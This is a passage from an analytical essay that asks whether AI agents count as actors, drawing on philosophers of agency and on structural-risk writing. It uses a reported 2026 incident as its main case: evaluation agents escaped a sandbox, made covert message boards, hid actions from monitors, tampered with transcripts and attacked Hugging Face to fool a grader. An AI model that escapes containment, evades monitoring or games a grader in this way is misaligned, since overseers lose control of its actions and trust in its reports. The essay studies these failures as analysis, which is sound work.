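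Even the repair largely fits Ellul's view that techniques are linked together. OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out, and the company fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression program that has nothing to do with AI but that much of the web's software relies on. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without realising that it was a security risk, and had not released a new version at the time.

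The Straits Times also reports that METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation has verified this.

The pauses are decent evidence that a company's leaders can stop their own systems, and the leaders were trying to restore control in the second sense. The pauses are much weaker evidence that anybody directs the technical order. Each company acted for itself, for days or weeks, and gave reasons that concerned security and the behaviour of its models. None of the pauses was a decision about whether to build such systems. Better evidence against Ellul would be a company that kept a system paused after fixing it, or a law or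 agreement that kept a well-behaved and profitable model off the market. GPT-6.1 Astra could become a test of this, since OpenAI may release it once it stays within its limits. If that happens, it will be hard to argue that the company chose much more than the release date.

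## What a machine must do to count as an actor

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its limits, which could describe two different kinds of failure. One is like brake failure, which happens the same way wherever the driver is going. In the other, a system meets a barrier and tries another route, so how it fails depends on its goal. People naturally say that this second kind of system acted.

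Whether they are right depends on what acting requires, and philosophers disagree widely about this. An actor, as defined earlier, is an artefact whose own goal-directed behaviour is needed to explain what happened. The criteria below run from the least demanding to the most. The least demanding also count many older things as actors, so they are poor support for a new category of technology.

### Making a difference

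The French sociologist Bruno Latour had the broadest criterion. In *Reassembling the Social* (2005), he counts anything that changes a state of affairs as an actor. The test is whether somebody's action would have gone differently without the thing.

Latour thought that sociologists described social life as though only people took part in it, and so missed much of what holds it together. In *Pandora's Hope* (1999), he discusses a speed bump on a university campus. Drivers who would ignore a sign slow down for the bump, and their reason changes from protecting students to protecting their car's suspension. The bump does work that the university could have given to a police officer posted there all day, and an account that leaves it out can't explain why the cars slow down.

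Latour applies the same reasoning to the American slogan about guns that Feenberg used to illustrate instrumentalism. He rejects both the claim that the gun does the killing and the claim that the person does. Someone who picks up a gun may end up with a goal that neither the person nor the gun had before, as when a man who only wanted to hurt an enemy shoots him dead.

On this criterion, AI breaks no categories. The invoice agent acts, but so do the Friday deadline and the customer's dead email address, since the threat might not have gone out without them. An accident investigator could find this useful, because it discourages her from settling on a culprit too early. But the email address only helped to bring the threat about, whereas the agent would have looked for a phone number if the threat had bounced. Latour's term covers both without distinguishing them. He could fairly reply that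 he never meant it to sort things into kinds, but then we can't use it to decide whether AI agents need a kind of their own.

### Interacting and adapting

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders wanted a definition of agency that would cover software without settling whether software has a mind. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) sets three conditions. *Interactivity* means that a system and its surroundings act on each other. *Autonomy* means that the system can change its own state without an outside trigger. *Adaptability* means that what happens to the system can change the rules by which it changes state. A doorbell fails the last two conditions because it does nothing until someone presses it, and being pressed never changes the rules it follows.

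Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the *level of abstraction*, which is the set of features an observer chooses to record. One of Floridi and Sanders's examples is a machine for playing noughts and crosses that the British researcher Donald Michie built from about 300 matchboxes in the early 1960s. Each box represents a position in the game and holds beads whose colours represent moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose the machine's move, then adds beads of that colour after a win or removes some after a loss. Someone who watches a single game sees the machine respond to its opponent but not improve. Someone who watches a whole tournament also sees it improve, and at that level it counts as an agent. Someone who looks inside the boxes sees only a fixed rule for adding and removing beads, and the machine no longer seems to learn.

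The level matters just as much for an AI agent. A language model on its own interacts but is neither autonomous nor adaptable in this sense. With the harness included, the invoice agent meets all three conditions, because it also starts each new round unprompted, and what a customer said on Tuesday changes how it handles her on Wednesday.

Some much simpler machines do too. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe a "smart" vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room by moving around it, then periodically starts up to check the dust. They see little reason to deny it some claim to being an agent, as long as we keep its limits in mind. They say the same of a sponge larva, which has only a precursor of a nervous system but can swim towards light and find a place on a reef to settle.

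Floridi and Sanders needed a low bar because they wanted to hold software accountable without blaming it. If a program does harm, people can treat it as the source of the harm and modify or delete it, whether or not it has mental states. In a later lecture, announced in Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Floridi makes the bolder claim that AI is a radically new kind of agency, one that acts effectively "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning". On his view, AI can act intelligently without being intelligent, which people had always assumed was impossible.

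The main objection is that agency of this kind leaves out something the word normally implies. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier proposes a narrower sense, in which something is an agent if things can be "up to" it. For example, it isn't up to a vacuum cleaner whether the carpet needs vacuuming. She questions whether large language models are agents, but also rejects Floridi's view that they have no intelligence.

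In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium held by the Canadian AI consortium IVADO, Facal (2026) writes that the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran suggested present AI may be intelligence without agency, which reverses Floridi's formula. For Barandiaran, an agent must keep itself going by interacting with its surroundings, as bacteria do and language models do not, so that some outcomes matter to it. He and Floridi could agree about everything an invoice agent did, so much of their disagreement is about the word "agent". Barandiaran's condition does identify a real difference, since an unpaid invoice does the agent no harm. But a person can explain why the agent sent the threat without supposing that the debt mattered to it in the way that hunger matters to an animal.

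### Having beliefs and goals

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance gives a stricter criterion. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, uses a thermostat to contrast it with two other ways of understanding a thing. Someone taking the *physical stance* describes how a circuit closes or breaks as the temperature changes. Someone taking the *design stance* adds that the circuit is for keeping a room at a steady temperature. People turn to the intentional stance when neither is enough. If a neighbour likes Handel, one can predict that she will buy a ticket when the opera puts on *Orlando*, without knowing anything about her brain. Dennett counts a thing as an intentional system if this stance makes it "usefully and voluminously predictable".

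He argues that the stance picks up patterns that a lower-level description misses. Someone who could compute every multiplication inside the invoice agent would predict Monday's email, Wednesday's phone call and Thursday's threat, but as unrelated outputs. They would need to attribute a goal to the agent to see that all three are ways of getting one debt paid. The goal also suggests what the agent might do next.

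Many people find this definition too loose, because it seems to put agency in the eye of the beholder. The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, therefore changes it in one respect. He treats a good explanation in terms of goals as evidence that a system is an agent, much as the success of explanations that cite gravity is evidence that gravity exists. Free will, on his account, requires three things. The system must pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires, it must have alternatives to choose from, and those states must make the difference to what it does. (The title sounds wilder than the thesis. List doesn't require a system with free will to be conscious, unpredictable or able to override physics, and he thinks moral responsibility needs a good deal more.)

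Critics deny that language models have beliefs, since the same model may give inconsistent answers to different people and only produces text that fits statistically. List replies with an argument from the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that a system trained only to predict text might still form internal states that work as beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. Whether a particular model has done so is largely an empirical question. List also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who in 2023 found individual units in language models that reliably encode where places are.

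The requirement that an actor could have done otherwise seems hard for software to meet, because a computer in exactly the same state, with the same random numbers, does exactly the same thing. List replies that what is possible depends on the level at which one describes a system. Suppose one large debt remains, three emails have gone unanswered and the deadline is a day away. A huge number of exact machine states fit that description. Some lead to a phone call and others to a threat, so both are possible at the level of debts and deadlines, even if each exact state allows only one. People are in the same position if their brains obey deterministic laws, yet political scientists still explain votes by assuming that voters had a choice.

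List's two tests for causal control are whether the system would have acted differently without the goal, and whether it would have acted the same way with the goal in other similar circumstances. Software suits these tests unusually well because an engineer can rerun it under changed conditions, which nobody can do with a human clerk. She can restart the invoice agent from a copy saved on Monday, ask it only to record who has paid, and see whether the threat disappears. She can then restore the original goal, change the customer's name and the wording of the replies, and see whether the threat comes back. The tests may also show that something other than the goal controlled the action. OpenAI's agents trespassed far less in the harness of its public products, where the company had changed only the surrounding code and instructions.

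The July attack on Hugging Face gives the intentional explanation its best support. Many of the agents could have submitted their flags and passed, but they held back because they feared a grader that OpenAI's version of the test did not include. Since the grader was absent, no feature of the test explains the detour. The explanation has to cite what the agents took to be true and what they were trying to achieve, as it would for a man who carries an umbrella all day because of a wrong forecast. A thermostat next to a hot lamp also responds to warmth that the rest of the room lacks, but it can only switch off the heating. The agents combined their mistake with other information to work out new moves, including breaking into a company that might know how the grader worked.

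List does not count thermostats or chess computers as agents. A chess computer seems to weigh its options, but one can describe it instead as a fixed rule that leads from each position to the next, with no mention of choosing, and apparently lose nothing. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025) is more inclusive, because ascribing a goal such as taking the opponent's queen can help people understand what a chess program is doing. List partly concedes this in a footnote, since the rule may itself have to mention the score that the program maximises, and would then still include the goal implicitly.

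A language model can also be described as a rule that leads from some text to the next piece of text. List needs a reason to accept this kind of description for chess but not for an AI agent, and he says that other kinds of explanation become infeasible in practice once a system is complex enough. That makes agency seem to depend on human ignorance, which better methods of reading neural networks could reduce. A better reason is that the two rules, though both short, differ in how much they help us predict. "It plays the move with the highest score" lets us predict a good deal about the next game, while "It produces likely text" gives us no idea what the invoice agent will do when the customer's phone is off. A complete map of the network might someday let us predict that, but probably by locating something in it that stands for the unpaid debt.

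The main objection to this criterion is that people attribute goals too readily. Wong mentions a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which subjects attributed agency to flat geometric figures that seemed to move. Requiring the goal to improve predictions rules out many such cases. Wong thinks a deeper problem remains, because if researchers opened up a system and found nothing that could support agency, they would surely stop calling it an agent, however well treating it as one had worked. Suppose the invoice agent's letters came from an astronomically long table of prewritten replies to every possible situation. The engineer's restarts would give the same results as before, but nothing inside the system would represent the debt or the goal, so it would fail List's condition of causal control. Testing for agency therefore requires examining a system's internal workings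 as well as its behavior.

At the IVADO symposium, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi denied that present language models have any beliefs, desires or intentions. Facal reports her view that they are statistical systems reproducing patterns in human text, and that resembling an agent does not imply having an agent's capacities. She is right that resemblance alone proves little. But the case of the missing grader rests on a goal and a false belief accounting for several days of otherwise very puzzling behaviour, not on the agents sounding like people.

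### Acting for reasons

Most philosophers of action require more than successful prediction. On the standard picture, which Wong takes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), an action is intentional if the agent can say, from her own point of view, why she did it, even if she hadn't rehearsed the answer. An AI agent can answer "Why?" on request, but that doesn't show that the answer describes anything that guided its behavior.

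In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) develops a strict version of this idea to decide who can bear moral responsibility. He contrasts deceiving someone with causing harm during an epileptic seizure. The deceiver can justify or disown the act because it expressed a commitment of his, while the person who had the seizure has nothing to answer for. Keshet argues that commitment requires both the ability to regard an action as one's own and *intrinsic intentionality*, meaning thoughts that are about something for the one who has them. He denies that language models have either, and concludes that responsibility stays with the people and institutions behind them.

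*Derived* intentionality, unlike intrinsic intentionality, comes from the people who interpret a thing. A person who believes there is a dog in an empty yard is mistaken. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room is broken rather than mistaken, because its reading is about temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet argues that language models, like the thermometer, have only derived intentionality. They calculate a probability for each possible next word and draw one, and a weighted draw is no more a choice than a roll of the dice. On his account, newer models that write out several lines of reasoning and keep the most consistent one are still drawing words and don't recognise any reason as a reason.

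This criterion admits competent adults and excludes every AI agent now running. The argument from the mechanism is weaker than it looks, because a description of neurons firing contains no deliberation either, and List's point about levels applies to brains and software alike. Keshet also describes training as learning to predict the next word of human text, with sampling only afterwards. That fits the first stage, but in the reinforcement learning that follows, a model learns from attempts it has sampled itself. These points don't show that the agents had commitments, but they remove one of Keshet's reasons for ruling them out.

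The thermometer comparison is also imperfect. When the invoice agent calls a number, reaches a bakery and goes back to find the right number, "mistake" is a better word for what happened than "malfunction". Keshet could say that the number still means nothing *to the agent*. He may be right, but it is hard to see what behaviour would be evidence against his view, and nobody yet knows what to look for inside the model.

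Wong argues that judging a machine by its behaviour can lead people to see agency where there is none. Researchers who look at internal structure instead can miss agency, because they tend to start from creatures they already accept as agents and then look for something similar. He wants both kinds of evidence, and in 2024 he found the case for ChatGPT unconvincing. People in one study took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real humans. But ChatGPT did poorly on tests of abstract reasoning such as François Chollet's ARC puzzles, and researchers didn't understand what inside it produced its abilities.

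The first reservation is weaker now, since newer models do far better on the original version of the puzzles. The second still stands and probably matters more.

Dung offers a version of the criterion that researchers could at least try to test. A system acts for reasons if it meets two conditions. The first is that it has beliefs, meaning information it can combine with different goals and correct when new evidence arrives. The second is that it can represent its reasons as reasons and endorse or reject them. Dung thinks these conditions together are enough, and he does not include consciousness among them.

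Some of the July records look a little like this. The agent that noted what its user had authorised was applying a rule to its own conduct. But other agents wrote much the same and carried on, so it isn't clear that such sentences guided their behaviour. To show that such a sentence works as a reason, researchers would have to change it, or remove whatever underlies it in the model, and find that the behaviour changes to match. Until someone does this, it seems fair to call acting for reasons unproven in present systems, which is a weaker conclusion than Keshet's.

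### Agency by degrees

All these criteria sort machines into actors and non-actors, but a growing number of philosophers prefer to treat agency as a matter of degree. Dung breaks agency down into five dimensions, and a system can be high on one and low on another. The invoice examples below are only illustrations.

| Dimension | What raises it | With the invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in many situations, despite disturbances | Email fails, so the agent telephones |
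| Autonomy | Starting activity unaided, and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | It begins each round itself, though the clerk had to set it going |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world with nobody in between | It sends the letters itself |
| Planning | Acting now for the sake of something much later | On Monday it looks up a number to ring on Thursday |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons that one can examine and accept or reject | Unclear, even if it writes that a threat would break the firm's policy |

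Agency requires goal-directedness, because the other dimensions of agency matter only in pursuit of a goal. A robot that moves at random isn't an agent, even if it runs all day and affects its surroundings. The other dimensions can vary independently. For example, people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, score low on efficacy and high on everything else. So there is often no simple answer to which of two systems is more of an agent. Dung calls one system more of an agent without qualification only if it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on some.

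He also separates goals from habits, a distinction that matters for systems that learn from rewards. Under habitual control, an animal repeats whatever has been rewarded before. Under goal-directed control, it works out what an action will lead to and how much it values that outcome now. Psychologists tell the two apart by making the reward worthless to the animal. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food and then lost its taste for it will stop pressing if the food was its goal, but may keep pressing out of habit. A similar test should work for AI agents. If the clerk tells the invoice agent halfway through that every debt has been settled and it still looks for ways into the customer's files, it is acting out of trained habit rather than pursuing the goal of getting paid.

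Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four dimensions and are more interested in regulation than in minds. They explicitly don't require an agent to have mental states like those of people. Each of their scales runs from 0 to 5:

- *Autonomy* is low when a system can act only as its principal dictates and high when it needs no oversight.
- *Efficacy* combines how much a system can change with where it acts. A simulation counts for least, a setting where people carry out the system's suggestions counts for more, and the physical world counts for most.
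- *Goal complexity* rises from one goal pursued directly, through goals that need breaking into many sub-goals, to generating goals of its own.
- *Generality* rises from a single speciality to the full range of human mental work.

Generality is an odd measure of agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate ChatGPT-3.5, which could only answer messages, above a Waymo driverless car for generality, because it could translate and give advice while the car could only drive. An animal such as a wolf would also score low. But generality does help indicate how far a system's effects might spread, which regulators want to know.

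### Four systems on one scale

The ratings below apply Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels to four things they did not rate, and the numbers are the author's judgement. The coding agent works for days on a firm's live software, and the company is a large manufacturer.

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1: one automated task | 3: small effects, but physical ones | 1: one goal, pursued directly | 1: one speciality |
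| Chess program | 3: plays alone, though people start and end games | 1: confined to the board | 2: one goal, long sequences of moves | 1: one speciality |
| Long-running coding agent | 4: works unaided within set conditions | 3: lasting changes, to software | 4: many sub-goals to order and balance | 3: several kinds of mental work |
| Company | 4: runs itself, under owners and the law | 4: lasting changes, to the physical world | 5: sets new goals for itself | 4: can hire for most kinds of work |

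The chess program's row follows the published rating of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. That rating is generous on autonomy, because the definition of level 1, read literally, fits any system that does a single task by itself. A strict judge could therefore give the chess program the same autonomy level as the thermostat.

The thermostat scores 3 for efficacy, the same as the published rating of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that could operate a computer. This surprising match follows from the definitions, which give a 3 to even limited effects in the physical world. A thermostat changes the temperature of a room with no person in between. Efficacy measures how much a system can affect its surroundings, and a system can have a lot of it with hardly any goal-directedness, as Latour's concrete does.

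The coding agent's efficacy score is the least certain one here, because live servers are neither a simulation nor a physical place, and the agent acts on them without a person in between. A judge might treat them like the physical world and give a 4, on the grounds that nobody can simply reset the damage. The same agent in a sealed test machine would score 1 or 2. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that such profiles change when developers add software tools or deploy a model differently. In July the agents changed their own profile by escaping the sealed environment they were meant to work in, so a rating made on the day of launch would have been out of date by the weekend.

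By Dung's rule for comparisons, the coding agent has more agency than the chess program because it scores higher on every scale. The thermostat and the chess program can't be ranked against each other. The company scores at least as high as the coding agent on every scale, which counts against the view that a high score marks a new kind of thing, since companies have existed for centuries. Companies also do better on commitment than any AI system, because they sign contracts, keep or break them, and answer for them in court. List accepts the parallel and thinks that suitably organised groups probably also meet his conditions for free will.

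### Whether AI agents need a category of their own

Agents that run for days make a difference, and with their harness they interact and adapt. Speed bumps also make a difference, and Michie's matchboxes also interact and adapt, so meeting these criteria gives no reason for a new category. A category that required commitments or a life to maintain would currently be empty. The remaining criterion, the intentional one, is also the closest to the definition of an actor, since both depend on whether an explanation has to cite the system's goals. Agents have met it in at least some well-documented runs, most clearly when they hid from a grader that did not exist.

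Whether a machine counts as an actor is a matter of degree, but the distinction is still useful, just as "child" and "adult" are useful words even though nobody can say on which day one becomes the other. A machine can count as an actor once citing a goal predicts things that a description of its mechanism leaves out, and people can investigate this case by case.

The comparison with companies is more serious because it suggests that made things with goals already exist. But a company acts only through people. When a firm sends a customer a threatening letter, some person wrote or approved it, and that person could have refused and can still explain the decision. The coding agent acts without such a person. It would therefore be a new kind of actor among technologies, though not in the world. That distinction would not have impressed Ellul, who counted organisation as technique along with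 machinery.

The category is also narrower than its name suggests. Chai and Railton say, in a version of their paper updated in July 2026, that people still set most of the end goals of AI agents, and that the agents are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. An agent whose goals are set by people can still be an actor, though some would call it an instrument. The definition of an actor depends on whose behaviour one must cite in an explanation, and a goal set by a person doesn't explain why the agent pursued it by one route and not another.

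The label "actor" fits a stretch of behaviour better than it fits a product. If the invoice agent sends a standard reminder on Monday, a mailing program would have done the same, and we can explain the reminder without citing any goal of the agent's own. Explaining what it does on Thursday, after three failed approaches, does require such a goal. The 10,000 agents that swamped the address register were of the same make, but citing each agent's goal doesn't help explain the collapse.

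## What structural explanations leave out about AI agents

The structural framing works well for cases like the swamped address register because it places the cause in incentives, institutions and the combined effect of many systems. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) introduced the idea of structural risk when most discussions sorted AI dangers into misuse, where somebody uses a system for bad ends, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend.

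Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the labels "accident" and "misuse" draw attention to the last step before the harm, and so to remedies such as codes of ethics for engineers and punishment for culprits. Their counterexample is the European railways of 1914, which ran as their designers intended and which nobody misused. On one prominent account, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and this helped turn a set of largely defensive decisions into a world war.

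AI could do harm in the same way. A nuclear power deters attack because it could still strike back afterwards. If AI made hidden missiles and submarines easier to track, a state that only wanted to defend itself might fear losing that ability and escalate early in a crisis, and any fighting that followed need not involve an AI system.

Structure also affects how people build AI. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

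Someone who thinks in terms of misuse or accidents imagines one person behaving differently, such as an engineer being more patient. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations such a change would leave the risk much the same. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* compares this idea to the researcher Andrew Critch's "Robust Agent-Agnostic Process", which continues no matter which participants are replaced. It also concedes that a category of risks in which structural causes matter most would have vague boundaries.

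### The missing agent

Zwetsloot and Dafoe contrast structure with agency, but the "agent" in their article is always a person, either a malicious user or a careless engineer. They treat a misbehaving AI system as something an engineer should have made more reliable. This was sensible in 2019, but it doesn't account for a system whose own pursuit of a goal explains the harm.

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), Chan and colleagues ask researchers to anticipate harms from the growing agency of machine-learning systems. This adds to the structural framing without contradicting it. They also stress the economic and military incentives to build such systems, and they insist that people remain responsible for preventing harm even when a system has some agency.

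The forum essay *AGI isn't just a technology* goes further. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with abilities as broad as a person's.) It argues that technologies do what people design them to do, apart from accidents and side effects, while a full agent pursues goals and chooses its own sub-goals, which might include stopping people from interfering. Calling AGI a technology is therefore like calling humans animals, which is true but misleading about how they behave. When the essay appeared, it could still say that no existing AI made new plans to reach long-range goals, and a commenter objected that language models merely react and "then go silent again." That was a fair description of chatbots, but not of agents that spent days on a plan to fool a grader.

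The essay also leaves out cases such as trains that ran exactly as designed. It contrasts a thing that decides to kill you with a thing that kills you by accident or misuse, a division that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had shown to be incomplete.

Still, the essay identifies something the structural framing tends to miss, which is how the cause of a harm responds to a remedy. If the generals of 1914 had loosened their railway timetables, the railways would not have adapted in a way that made war likely again. An AI agent that loses one route to its goal may look for another, so a remedy that works at first may later fail.

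A defender of the structural framing can reply that structures adjust too, as when a government closes a tax loophole and accountants find another. But in that case people with goals do the adjusting, and structural analysts have long allowed for this by assuming that firms will respond to a rule. With AI agents, analysts also have to allow for a firm's software responding, possibly in pursuit of something the firm doesn't want.

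### Change one and keep the other

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's question about what would have changed the outcome can be turned into a test with two halves:

- **Change the incentives and keep the system.** Alter the pressures on the people involved, or the arrangements around the system, and ask whether the harm goes away and stays away.
- **Change the system and keep the incentives.** Alter what the system pursues, or how far it will go in pursuit of it, while everyone around it faces the same pressures.

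The explanation to act on is the structural one if only a change of incentives removes the harm, and the agent one if only a change of AI system does. If either change alone removes the harm, the harm needed both causes. If neither does, the proposed causes are wrong, or the harm could happen in more than one way.

Training rewards could count as part of either the system or its surroundings, because they are a kind of incentive. But they work by changing the model, so altering them changes the system, whereas telling a finished model how someone will grade its work changes its surroundings.

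The test is easy to apply to the register. Staggering the agents' starting times prevents the collapse, but giving them different goals doesn't, as long as they still look up an address at nine and retry after a minute. The test gives the same result for the Uber crash. Without the pressure on the engineers, the brake would probably have stayed on, but changing the car's goal would not have helped while the brake was off.

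### The test applied to the July attack

OpenAI accidentally ran part of the test. Its agents fetched software packages from a service called Artifactory, which they had also turned into a message board, and by early July their heavy traffic had crashed it. Over 5 and 6 July, OpenAI withdrew the agents' shared password, blocked the weak points it knew about and brought up a rebuilt version, which wiped the board. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July an agent had reached the public internet again, and that afternoon agents were leaving messages in folder names, which needed no password. OpenAI had changed the agents' surroundings but not the model, and the harm came back within about a day. It then grew into the attack on Hugging Face.

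This doesn't quite show that the agents adjusted to the remedy. Each run started afresh, so the agents may not have known that anyone had closed a route. A leaking roof also drips from a second hole when somebody patches the first, but that hole must already exist, whereas the agents made a notice board out of folder names and combined several previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI had trained this model while the old board existed, so the agents may also have started with a habit of looking for one.

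The nonexistent grader is better evidence. The agents expected a check on how they had obtained their flags, which is the remedy a sensible examiner would add to stop cheating, but most did not return to honest work. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its dataset expressed interest in tampering with their own transcripts. In 96 transcripts, about 7%, it found clear evidence of an agent that appeared to run one command while running another. All the cases it saw were small tests. OpenAI says that no such attempt affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two are describing different records. If the agents had expected no check, most could have submitted their flags and left Hugging Face alone. The expected check seems to have made the harm worse even though it existed only in the agents' reasoning, and it is hard to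 think of a similar case involving a flood or a railway timetable.

The evidence for a structural explanation is OpenAI's finding that its agents trespassed far less in the harness of its public products. The model's weights were the same, so the trespassing did not depend on the weights alone. But the harness can reasonably be counted as part of the system, so the result leaves open whether, under the test, the trespassing came from the system or its surroundings.

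There is less evidence from changing the model while keeping everything else the same. METR reports that OpenAI launched its agents across several models, yet nearly all of those in the attack ran on the internal research model. This is consistent with the model having mattered, but it proves little unless we know how many agents ran on each model and for how long. OpenAI also reviewed one of the internal model's training runs. The rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data the agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. The model changed during that run, while the company and its competitors stayed much the same.

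The structural framing fits the individual agents surprisingly well. Other agents had started a message board by a different method about five hours before one agent set up the main board. Two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, much as Bell and Gray both arrived at the telephone. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began soon joined in, and the few that refused did not stop it. Removing any single agent would therefore have changed very little, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe would expect of a structural harm. But nearly all the agents ran on the same model, and removing that model might have changed a great deal.

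Nobody has tested what role pressures on the company played. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the investigation, covering the models, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the benchmark. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how training had produced the behaviour. The best independent evidence about July is therefore about agents, which may make the agent framing look stronger than it is. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

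### Four causes and four remedies

Each of the four categories names a different cause for the attack, and so recommends something different.

| Category | Cause it names | Remedy it implies | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | People set up the test badly, with safeguards off, unsolvable tasks in the set and a password that many agents shared | Correct the set-up, and hold those in charge of it responsible | Withdrew the password, extended monitoring to evaluations, began writing clearer rules on who can stop a run |
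| Environment | Huge numbers of tireless agents changed conditions for everyone within reach, so that a password someone had left in public became a way in | Strengthen shared software, and limit what large groups of agents can reach | Isolated its test machines further, restricted internet access, reported the Artifactory flaw to its maker |
| Autonomous technique | Companies build ever more capable and persistent models because their rivals do | Slow the whole field, by law or by agreement | Paused some of its own training for a few weeks |
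| Actor | The agents were after a pass mark and looked for another route when one closed | Change what the model pursues and when it gives up, or withdraw it | Extended rewards for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, began training models to distrust unauthorised instructions, took the internal model out of use |

The company acted on every row, but on the third it acted alone and only briefly. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment, the match between what a model pursues and what its developer intends, as a failure of security.

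Even the security measures are designed to stop an actor. OpenAI's plan includes tripwires that work by deception, AI agents that continually attack the company's own defences, and independent layers of protection, so that getting past one is not enough. Decoys, by contrast, would be useless against a flood. People who describe agents only in structural terms may well choose the right place to intervene but build a defence too simple for what it has to stop.

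The instrument row has some support, because OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack by ordinary means. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that it did not need to be stopped. The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not realise how significant the board was. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI had already studied this incident, and a new one would be harder to recognise.

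Whether these lapses are structural depends on why they happened. If one tired person made a bad call on 27 June, Zwetsloot and Dafoe would class it as an accident. If anyone in that job would have made the same call, because no rule told them to escalate or because stopping a run was costly, the cause is structural. OpenAI's decision to write new escalation rules suggests it suspects that a missing rule was at least part of the cause.

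Calling an explanation "structural" also affects who gets blamed. In a comment under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah says the word sounds to him as though no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. That reading of the July events would understate the responsibility of OpenAI, which chose the safeguards, launched the agents and restarted the tests. People can easily take a structural explanation as an excuse, but it doesn't have to excuse anyone. Uber's engineers were under pressure, but they were still the ones who switched off the brake.

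### Losing influence to obedient machines

The strongest reply to the agent framing is that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system tried to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that incremental progress in AI could weaken human influence over the systems that societies depend on, to the point of an existential catastrophe. Present trends and incentives could be enough to cause this without a sudden breakthrough.

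A firm that needs clerks has to listen to them a little, and a government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep people in work and reasonably content. If agents do the work, the firm might no longer have to listen, and the government could tax the firm instead. Each step might be legal, profitable and even popular, while people lose the bargaining power they had from being needed.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the work of many agents, none of which causes a decisive event alone. In the version it describes, capable AI spreads, displaces people from paid work, and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. Much of the remedy then lies in managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

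Changing the systems while keeping the incentives would leave the harm in place. If every AI agent did exactly what its user asked, stopped when told to and never touched a system that was out of bounds, firms would still replace their clerks, and probably faster, since they would rather buy an obedient agent than one that threatens customers. Changing the incentives might prevent the harm, for example by giving people an income and a political voice that don't depend on their work. Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination, comprehensive regulation and major social interventions, none of which involves making a model behave better.

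*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume, openly or not, that technical progress in AI will continue without interruption. The pauses of 2026 did interrupt it, but they were short and hardly affected the use of existing models. Dependence on AI could also keep growing for years with the models that companies already sell, so a pause in training would not necessarily stop it.

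The argument also explains less about whether people could reverse their growing dependence on agents. Suppose a country lets agents run its debt collection, benefit payments and much of its tax office, then passes a law requiring a person to approve every decision. If the agents are indifferent to who decides, they will wait for approval. If they resemble the ones in the July tests, some may treat approval as an obstacle to finishing the job and look for a way round it. Their agency would then make the dependence harder to undo, even though agency did not cause it.

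### Two questions about the same event

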